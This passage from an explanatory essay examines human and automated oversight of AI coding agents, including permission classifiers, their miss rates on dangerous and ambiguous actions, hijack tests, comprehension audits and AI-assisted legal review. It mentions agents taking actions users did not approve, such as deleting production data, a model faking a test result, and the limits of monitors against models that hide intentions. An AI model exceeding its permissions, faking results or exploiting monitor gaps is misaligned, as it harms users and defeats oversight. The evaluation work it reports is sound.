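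Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. The filter alone would wrongly block about 850 good actions and miss fewer than one dangerous action on average. With both stages, the classifier would wrongly block about 40 and miss between one and two. The reasoning stage therefore prevents about 810 false alarms but lets through about one more dangerous action. If each false alarm took a minute of someone's time, preventing them would save 13.5 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra action does, which could range from overwriting a scratch file to deleting a customer database.

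The reasoning stage makes the classifier better at telling good actions from bad, as well as more lenient. By the signal detection formula, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 2.9 to about 3.6. At that sensitivity, a stricter setting could in principle have kept misses at 6.6% with false alarms of about 1.8%, or 180 per 10,000 actions. Anthropic chose a setting with fewer interruptions and more misses. The comparison is rough because the miss and false-alarm rates come from different sets of actions. The full classifier's miss rate is also uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

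In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the deletion or other danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed change without agreeing to overwrite the repository's history. The user could quickly clarify this, but auto mode doesn't necessarily prompt them. It falls back to manual approval only after repeated blocks, and an action that the classifier wrongly approves produces no block. As a result, many of the cases that a person would judge better than the classifier are not among the exceptions sent to people.

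OpenAI has built a similar system for its own coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report on a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex ran 9,280 of them in its sandbox and needed permission for the other 720. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720. If each sound judgement took ten minutes, as in the earlier example, that would take 120 hours, compared with half an hour for the three that reached the user.

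The reviewing agent blocked 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee security and is not meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### What people caught in Anthropic's experiment

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

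The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's totals also give the overlap between them:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught six, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as likely to catch these commands as any others. Having people approve every action as a second layer, and blocking a command if either they or auto mode objected, would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

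The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the gap between the testers and auto mode. If the testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, still far below auto mode's 937. Fewer prompts alone would not have made them good reviewers of these commands.

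The 13.6% catch rate is a poor measure of what human review can achieve. The testers had nothing at stake, because neither the code nor the machine was theirs, and they might have caught more with stronger incentives to be vigilant. They also hadn't been told to look for danger, which may resemble ordinary use but sets a low standard. Nobody had the job of reading each command carefully, so the result doesn't show that auto mode beats careful review. Anthropic's announcement gives no false alarm rates from the experiment, so it compares only catch rates, one of the two components of oversight quality.

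Anthropic also sells the product it tested and chose the test commands. Its employees evidently trust auto mode. The software developer Simon Willison reports that when he asked staff how the company ran Claude Code safely, they said almost everyone there used auto mode.

Auto mode's score depends heavily on which cases it is tested on. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it independently on tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. It missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Ji and colleagues think this doesn't contradict the 17% figure, because their workload differed from Anthropic's. They ran the test in the spring, before Anthropic's later improvements, and did not measure how people would do on the same tasks. Even so, the gap between 11% misses on clearly dangerous commands and 81% on ambiguous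 ones suggests that the August experiment covered the kind of case a classifier handles best.

Adversarial tests by outside companies gave better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found that the miss rate on its synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the Claude models running in auto mode succeeded. The average success rate was 0.09% without auto mode or other added safeguards, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the automated check's effectiveness.

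### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic's data comes from actual use of Claude Code rather than an artificial setting. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because careful readers would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe. OpenAI's reviewing agent approves 99% of the requests it receives.

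Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. People evidently still exercise judgement when asked what the agent should do, rather than whether it may run a particular command. Many of them probably reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger. The rejection rate still supports asking people about plans, since one decision covers many later actions and is put in terms the user understands.

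For many users, the alternative to auto mode is very little review. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. For these people, an automated check that catches most dangerous actions is a clear improvement, however well a careful reviewer might do.

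Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

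This is the closest available evidence on outcomes, but it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those working on risky systems may have kept manual approval for that reason. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and serious harm occurred in 63 sessions in each mode, all of which were flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Randomly assigning users to modes and counting harms among all sessions, instead of only the flagged ones, would remove both problems.

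### How well people set limits and handle exceptions

The case for automated approval also depends on people doing their remaining work well. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment conducted independently of any AI company. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven overreached, for example by buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

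One group approved or denied every action. For another, a model had already approved eight actions and escalated ten, including all seven that overreached:

| | Person approves everything | Model approves routine actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Necessary actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |

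The automated check saved some effort without an obvious loss of quality. The difference in blocking between the groups of 34 and 44 people was under six points and could easily be chance. But quality didn't improve either. Participants who saw only ten prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for those who saw all 18, and still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. The model had escalated every overreaching action, so the participants were responsible for all the misses. However, eighteen actions are too few to cause much fatigue, and automated approval would have had more chance to help in a longer session.

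Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and overreach was common. These differences rule out a direct comparison, but they suggest that how well people review depends heavily on what the prompt tells them and how often they encounter a problem.

A third group set limits in advance. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. For private information, "never" would have blocked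 all of the overreach and none of the necessary actions, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

Yan assigned some later recruits directly to this group, but the result was similar among those assigned at random. The four categories were also very broad, and people who can't foresee which cases a rule will cover have good reason not to commit to one. Auto mode avoids this problem by supplying default rules, which users can change. In practice, Anthropic therefore sets most of the limits, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for an automated approval.

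*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises a deeper objection to leaving people only the exceptions. It applies what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. If Claude Code consults a developer after three blocks, several hours into a session, the developer has to work out what the agent was doing before judging whether it should continue. The paper draws on decades of automation research, but it is a position paper with no new experiment. Yan's study doesn't test the objection, because its participants had followed the whole day.

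### From approving actions to interrupting them

Supporters of automated approval can argue that experienced users find better ways to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

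Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. More experienced users stopped it in around 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

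The data also allow a less favourable reading. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* said of the same numbers that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The increase in interruptions might also result from the change of mode, since users who no longer get prompts can only stop the agent by interrupting it. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop something dangerous. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions users caught or missed, so it doesn't show whether the changes in how people supervise with experience are improvements.

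Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nuro, a company Anthropic presents as a successful user of auto mode, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished work in the morning, when it is too late to prevent any irreversible action.

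Anthropic argues from its findings that regulators should not require human approval of every action, which would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The tester experiment supports that argument, since people approving every action caught so little, but it isn't evidence against requiring careful review of a few actions. Claude judged that only about 0.8% of agents' actions on Anthropic's public interface for developers appeared irreversible. At that rate, the company in the earlier example would have 80 irreversible actions among its 10,000 each week. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 13 of its reviewers' 60 hours.

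Anthropic gives its own users similar advice: "For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself." To follow it, users have to know which actions are high-stakes before the agent takes them. If the agent takes thousands of actions a week, they would need an automated check to identify those too, and any high-stakes action the check missed would go ahead without careful review.

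## The case that accountability needs a person who understands the work

People who hold the third position can accept that automated checks catch more bad actions than tired reviewers do, but they argue that someone still has to answer for the work. In the earlier example of the wiped customer records, nobody at the company could explain the change that the automated check had approved. Nobody could readily repair it either, because repairing code starts with knowing how it works. If a person had approved the request without understanding it, the company would have had a named approver but still no one who could explain the change.

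On this view, an approval is only as good as the approver's judgement of the work. Someone who understands the work can explain why it should be accepted and can tell when those reasons stop applying. An approver who doesn't understand the work has formal control over it but can't exercise that control.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person absorbs the blame and this protects the system's reputation.

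Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the remaining backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

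Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission on the accident wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she points out that they decided wrongly because the information in the control room was wrong, and that other people had created those conditions. The designers had left out the reading the operators needed, and the managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe.

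The reviewer with 22 seconds for each approval is in a similar position. Elish's cases therefore support the claim that an organisation can't create accountability just by assigning someone to sign. They also show that understanding isn't enough. An engineer who understood every code change but had no power to delay a release could still be blamed for it. Gaube and colleagues state that an overseer needs both enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do it.

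### What rules on human oversight ask for

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. Ben Green surveyed 40 such policies in a draft of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that they assume people can oversee the algorithms, while the evidence suggests people can't. In the published version, Green (2022) concluded that these policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shirk accountability for the harm their algorithms do. For example, an agency that would struggle to defend a risk-scoring tool on its merits can instead say that an official reviews every score.

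Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. His critique supports the third position's attack on empty approvals, but he would make the institution answerable rather than rely on a better-informed official.

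Spatola (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, that discussions of current American policy tend to focus on whether a person can technically intervene and neglect whether that person is in a position to scrutinise anything. An agency that introduces AI to save time may also set productivity targets that discourage staff from questioning the AI's output. Spatola recommends that agencies test whether their staff can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly, which few rules on human review require.

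Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret output correctly. Overseers must also be able to override a system's output, stop the system and stay alert to the tendency to trust it automatically. Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 does not specify how much understanding is enough.

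Article 14 mainly requires an understanding of the system, which is less than understanding each piece of work it produces. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans and gives a probability. A radiologist may not know how the tool arrived at 80%, but she can read the scan and explain the diagnosis herself. A manager who approves a long code change without reading it knows the coding agent's general strengths and weaknesses but nothing about this change. Knowledge of the system is enough for the radiologist because she can judge the case independently.

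These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also doesn't treat a coding agent as high-risk merely because it writes a company's software, so most of the agents discussed so far fall outside Article 14.

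### Evidence that AI use reduces understanding

Bodkin and colleagues quote three staff members at leading AI companies who describe losing touch with work they are responsible for. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts on X as roon, wrote there that staff have no choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An unnamed employee quoted in Anthropic's 2026 report on recursive self-improvement described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

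Three remarks aren't enough to show how much code goes unread, and Selsam was writing to warn about risk. But the companies' own descriptions of their work also allow for unread code. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a series of steps in AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third, where people manage by exception. Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. By its definition, a person supervises that work, corrects its course and approves the results, but a person could do all of this without understanding the results.

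The best experimental evidence on understanding comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study conducted at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of them a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone could search the web. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library.

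The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be chance. An earlier pilot with 20 people also found lower scores with AI, along with a clear time saving, although some participants without AI had lost time to Python syntax problems unrelated to Trio.

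The largest gap was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to work out the causes themselves. Debugging is also the skill a person would need to explain why an AI system's code had failed.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

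| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or verify their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
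| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People without AI took about 23 minutes. Those who had the assistant write everything finished three or four minutes sooner but learned much less, while those who used the assistant and scored as well as the group without AI took about as long as that group. This fits the claim that people save time by understanding less. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway.

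Shen and Tamkin measured whether people learned a new library, not whether they understood the program they had submitted. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested that understanding in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only whatever snippets a question included.

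Students with the agent built more accurate pages in less time but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When they then had to add features to their pages without the agent, they did slightly better overall because they started from better code. But among students whose first version was equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. An organisation that relies on its staff to correct AI-written code would have fewer corrections to make, but its staff would be less able to make them.

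Reviewing the agent's edits helped only partly. Students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. Even the careful reviewers, who had been somewhat better programmers to begin with, scored below the average of the students who had written their own code. But Balepur and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups when they showed students a snippet and asked how changing it would affect the page's behavior. A person answering for a failure would have to work out something similar, so the results may overstate the loss for someone who can go back and read the code.

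Working developers report something similar. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), respondents said they lose track of what their code is supposed to do more often when they use AI, and have less control over its design. They reported practically no change in how much they find and fix bugs. The survey recorded their impressions and did not test whether they understood their code.

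*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. The experiments lasted an hour or two, and no participant had to keep working with the code afterwards. But they do show that people can finish AI-assisted work without understanding it, and that an ordinary review step doesn't reliably prevent this.

### How a comprehension audit would work

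Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to undergo comprehension audits, in which outside auditors examine the people responsible for a piece of research and development and report on how well they understand it. Each audit covers one "contribution", a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a completed experiment and its conclusions, a new training dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much an AI system did.

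The auditors need expertise in the field and long-term access to the company's code and documents. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as little evidence of human review. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram.

The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. The team may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Team members must say when an answer relies on something they learned after the work was done, because the audit tests whether they understood the work when they approved it.

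How much the team must know between them depends on the aspect:

- They need a deep understanding of the architecture and design, of how the software behaves and of the process they followed.
- For the key findings and the analysis of results, good familiarity is enough.
- They need only limited understanding of a model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the industry can fully explain those.

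The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap results in a failure. The team then stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses all releases, including internal ones, of any system that depends on it until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected systems. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

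A team can pass the audit even if it made a poor decision. Bodkin and colleagues say that an error of scientific judgement is not a failure of comprehension, as long as the team understands what it did. The audit therefore tests whether people can answer for their work, and a good result doesn't show that the work is sound.

The proposal divides accountability unusually between individuals and the organisation. Individuals do the explaining, but Bodkin and colleagues would forbid the company from disciplining them for a poor result. The organisation bears the consequences instead, because its release is halted. They designed it this way partly to avoid moral crumple zones, and it also gives staff less reason to bluff. The remaining pressure comes from managers who want to release on time and from auditors who depend on the company for access or income. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory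 audits by auditors the company doesn't choose.

Nobody has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of at least 22 audits with no binding consequences. If a tenth of contributions would fail, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. They estimate that the trial would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and seven hours per audit. It could show whether two auditors grade the same team alike. If it found no gaps, however, it couldn't show whether the company's staff understood everything or the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

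### Which replies meet the argument

Companies adopted these oversight methods to save time, but understanding the work takes time. The estimate of seven staff hours per audit leaves out the larger amount of time staff need to understand every contribution, since the auditors may choose any of them. This should take less time than judging every agent action separately, because a team may be able to explain a design, its tests and its likely failures without having read every line, but nobody has measured the difference.

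Supporters of the third position already say that accountability takes effort, so this reply doesn't refute their argument. But they still have to show that the result is worth the effort. For some work it plainly isn't. Balepur and colleagues accept that someone building a website for fun may not need to understand the code. But when a company changes the way it trains its most capable model, a few days of study is small compared with the cost of training the model again.

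The second reply is that an automated check may catch more bad work than a well-informed person would. This doesn't address the claim about answering for work. A check that catches 85 of 100 harmful changes leaves 15 that someone has to explain and repair. The company can also use the check and still require understanding, so a good catch rate is a reason to drop the requirement only if the company lacks the resources for both.

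The reply does have force against people who require understanding in order to prevent harm, as Bodkin and colleagues partly do. They argue that researchers who don't understand AI-written work are less likely to notice when it is flawed or when a model has faked a test result. If an automated check caught those problems more reliably, this reason for requiring understanding would be weaker. They answer that nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate, and that people also need to understand the code of the automated checks.

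The third reply, which addresses the argument most directly, is that responsibility can rest with an organisation and its records, so no individual needs to understand each piece of work. Bovens's definition of accountability allows the actor to be an organisation. Elish's account of Three Mile Island supports looking beyond the operator to the managers and designers, and Green assigns the main duty to institutions. Gaube and colleagues describe how a hospital might divide the work so that no single person follows all of it. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer watches for a decline in the model's performance, and a compliance officer can order retraining.

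An organisation can bear consequences, and its managers can justify the limits they set and the checks they chose. But it can explain a particular failure only if it has people who can work out what happened. Logs help, but someone has to interpret them, and a log may contain several thousand agent actions. If an AI system writes the explanation, whoever presents it to the customer is again vouching for something they can't judge.

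A company could still answer that its people don't need this understanding in advance. After a failure, it could assign an engineer to study the faulty change for as long as necessary, much as investigators reconstruct an air crash. Its engineers would then need to understand only the few changes that go wrong. Bovens's definition doesn't require the explanation to exist when the company approves the work.

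Bodkin and colleagues reject waiting for a failure in AI research and insist that a person understand the work when it is approved. A flaw in an experiment or a dataset can pass into a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and expensive to remove. Waiting works when failures are easy to notice and the damage can be undone, as with a broken web page that the company can restore from a backup. It works badly when someone deletes a database that has no copy, or when a model learns something nobody notices. It also requires the company to keep employing people who can reconstruct what an AI system did, and in Shen and Tamkin's study, AI users fell furthest behind in debugging.

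## Do people judge better and faster with AI help?

Each year, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases to its staff for manual review. A default judgment lets the plaintiff win because the defendant hasn't responded, and defendants respond in only 6% of the debt cases filed there. With nobody arguing for the defendant, the staff have to notice when a debt is too old to sue over or when the company suing can't show it owns the debt. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that a staff attorney has about four minutes for each case. The files they studied averaged about 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds a page.

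The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three law students independently checked each case against a written list of requirements, taking about 14 minutes each, and the majority answer counted as correct. Of these cases, 4% had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal time limit. In 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the award, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had a major defect.

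Worledge and colleagues then built an AI assistant and tested it on 66 other law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers gave some students, chosen at random, the assistant's recommendations with citations to the case file. The others saw the same files and checklist of seven requirements, without the recommendations.

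The students with AI help were both more accurate and faster. Averaged over the seven requirements, their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher (about 94%, compared with about 88% for the students without help), a relative gain of 6.0%. The assistant therefore cut errors by nearly half. Time per requirement fell by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37, which saved roughly a minute and a half per case.

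Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Students without help wrongly found a correctable error in 31% of the cases that had none, compared with 18% for students with help. Both groups caught most of the cases that did have one (86% and 89%). The evidence is thinner for major defects, where students caught eight of 11 without help and nine with it. Help most clearly improved the detection of requests for more money than the original complaint supported. Students caught 11 of these 18 cases without help and 17 with it.

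The students without AI also did much better than the court had done. They had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and more than twice the time, so the court might get some of the improvement it needs from a checklist and a few more minutes. The assistant might make the court's reviews more accurate without saving any time. At the pace of the students with AI help, checking the seven requirements takes a little over four minutes, about as long as a staff attorney already has for a case.

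### Why citations help

The assistant produces its citations in four steps:

1. Software converts the scanned filings into text and retrieves the pages most relevant to a requirement.
2. A language model copies out the quotes and tables it needs to judge that requirement.
3. Software looks for each quote and table in the original filing and discards any that it can't find.
4. The model writes a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites what is left.

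For example, a reviewer checking whether the plaintiff stated when the debtor last made a payment sees the recommendation, the date and the sentence that contains it. One click opens the page with the sentence highlighted. The reviewer no longer has to search for the sentence, but can still decide whether it answers the question.

The results for each requirement fit this explanation:

| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Time saved |
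|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and whether the suit came in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Evidence for the balance owed | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |

Time savings were largest on the four requirements where a reviewer has to search many pages for a particular fact. Establishing who owned the debt at each stage takes more reasoning, and the agreement to the debt is usually easy to find. The time savings on those two requirements could be due to chance. Only the first three accuracy gains are large enough to rule out chance.

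A plain summary may not help in the same way. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. A reader who doubts a summary has to search the document, whereas a highlight or citation leads straight to the passage.

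Citations have limits, though. The software in the third step can catch an invented quote, but it can't check whether a real quote settles the question. A citation also can't prove that something is missing. If the assistant reports that the file contains no evidence for the balance, the reviewer has to search the file to confirm this.

### Over-reliance in the court experiment

A person over-relies on AI when they accept a wrong recommendation that they could have recognised as wrong. Worledge and colleagues estimated over-reliance by looking for cases in which the assistant was wrong, a student using it agreed, and a student without it had answered correctly. They found a few such cases for each requirement, so the citations at best reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. But the students using the assistant corrected most of its mistakes.

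These losses were smaller than the gains from good advice, partly because the assistant was usually right. On its own, it judged about 93% of requirements correctly and did better than students working without help on all seven. A student who followed it too often would still have done better than one working alone.

The students used the assistant for only a few hours. Worledge and colleagues warn that over weeks or months reviewers might come to trust it too much or too little, and they plan a year-long study with the court. Staff who have handled hundreds of cases may also gain less from the assistant than newcomers do. If the court kept its four-minute average, the difference in accuracy might grow, because reviewers without help would have to skip more. The time saving could shrink or disappear if both groups used all the time they had.

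### One suggestion or several arguments

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let people report illegal content. A report has to explain why the content is illegal, which is difficult without legal training. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI help for this task with 450 people in Germany. Each participant went through a feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German criminal law, and had to pick the legal provision that each illegal post broke.

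A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision and a short reason for it. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions and had to choose between them. In both groups with AI help, the AI pointed to the right provision on one illegal post and a wrong provision on the other.

| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
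| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

People given a single suggestion were about half a minute faster when it was right, although the evidence for that difference is borderline. When it was wrong, more than half of them chose a wrong provision. People who had to weigh several arguments took longer but lost much less accuracy when the AI was wrong.

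The single suggestion saves time because people can skip comparing the alternatives, but that comparison is also how they would notice that the suggestion is wrong. If these accuracy rates held in general, the single suggestion would produce more correct reports when the AI was wrong less than about one time in seven, and the arguments would do better when it was wrong more often. However, the difference in accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance. If so, the arguments are more accurate at any error rate, and their only drawback is the extra time they take.

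Participants' accuracy also depended on the kind of mistake. It fell most when the wrong provision was close to the right one, such as incitement to crime in place of hate speech, and least when the provision had nothing to do with the post. If an AI system makes fewer absurd mistakes, a higher proportion of its remaining mistakes may be plausible ones, which people are worse at catching.

Sekwenz and colleagues also had two people rate the reasons participants wrote for their choices. The reasons were no better in either AI group than in the group without AI. People can therefore pick the right law more often without getting better at explaining why it applies, which matters if they have to answer for the decision.

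### When reviewers had more time but no AI help

AI help can also make a review slower. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Anoki, reviews AI-generated video ads for online shops. Each ad lasts 15 seconds and has four or five scenes. The video model may invent details, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. AI checkers compare each scene with the shop's photos and list possible faults, and a human reviewer accepts or rejects each one.

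With these findings on screen, a majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes in 60 ads. Two reviewers later saw the same ads without the findings and marked 26% on average. One of them had also taken part in the first round two weeks earlier, and marked 57% of the scenes with the findings and 19% without them.

A typical review took about 40% longer with the AI's findings (4.1 minutes) than without them (2.9 minutes), partly because the software makes reviewers vote on every finding. To see if time alone explained the difference in how many scenes were marked wrong, Agarwaal and colleagues looked at reviews without AI that lasted at least 4.1 minutes. In these, reviewers marked 35% of scenes as wrong, compared with 65% for the majority with AI help on the same ads. The slower reviewers exceeded the 26% average for reviews without AI, but still missed most of the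 faults that the AI had pointed out.

Nobody knows how many of the additional marks were right. The company has no independent labels for these ads, and a reviewer who agreed with a finding copied it into their own answer. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the agreement came from excessive trust.

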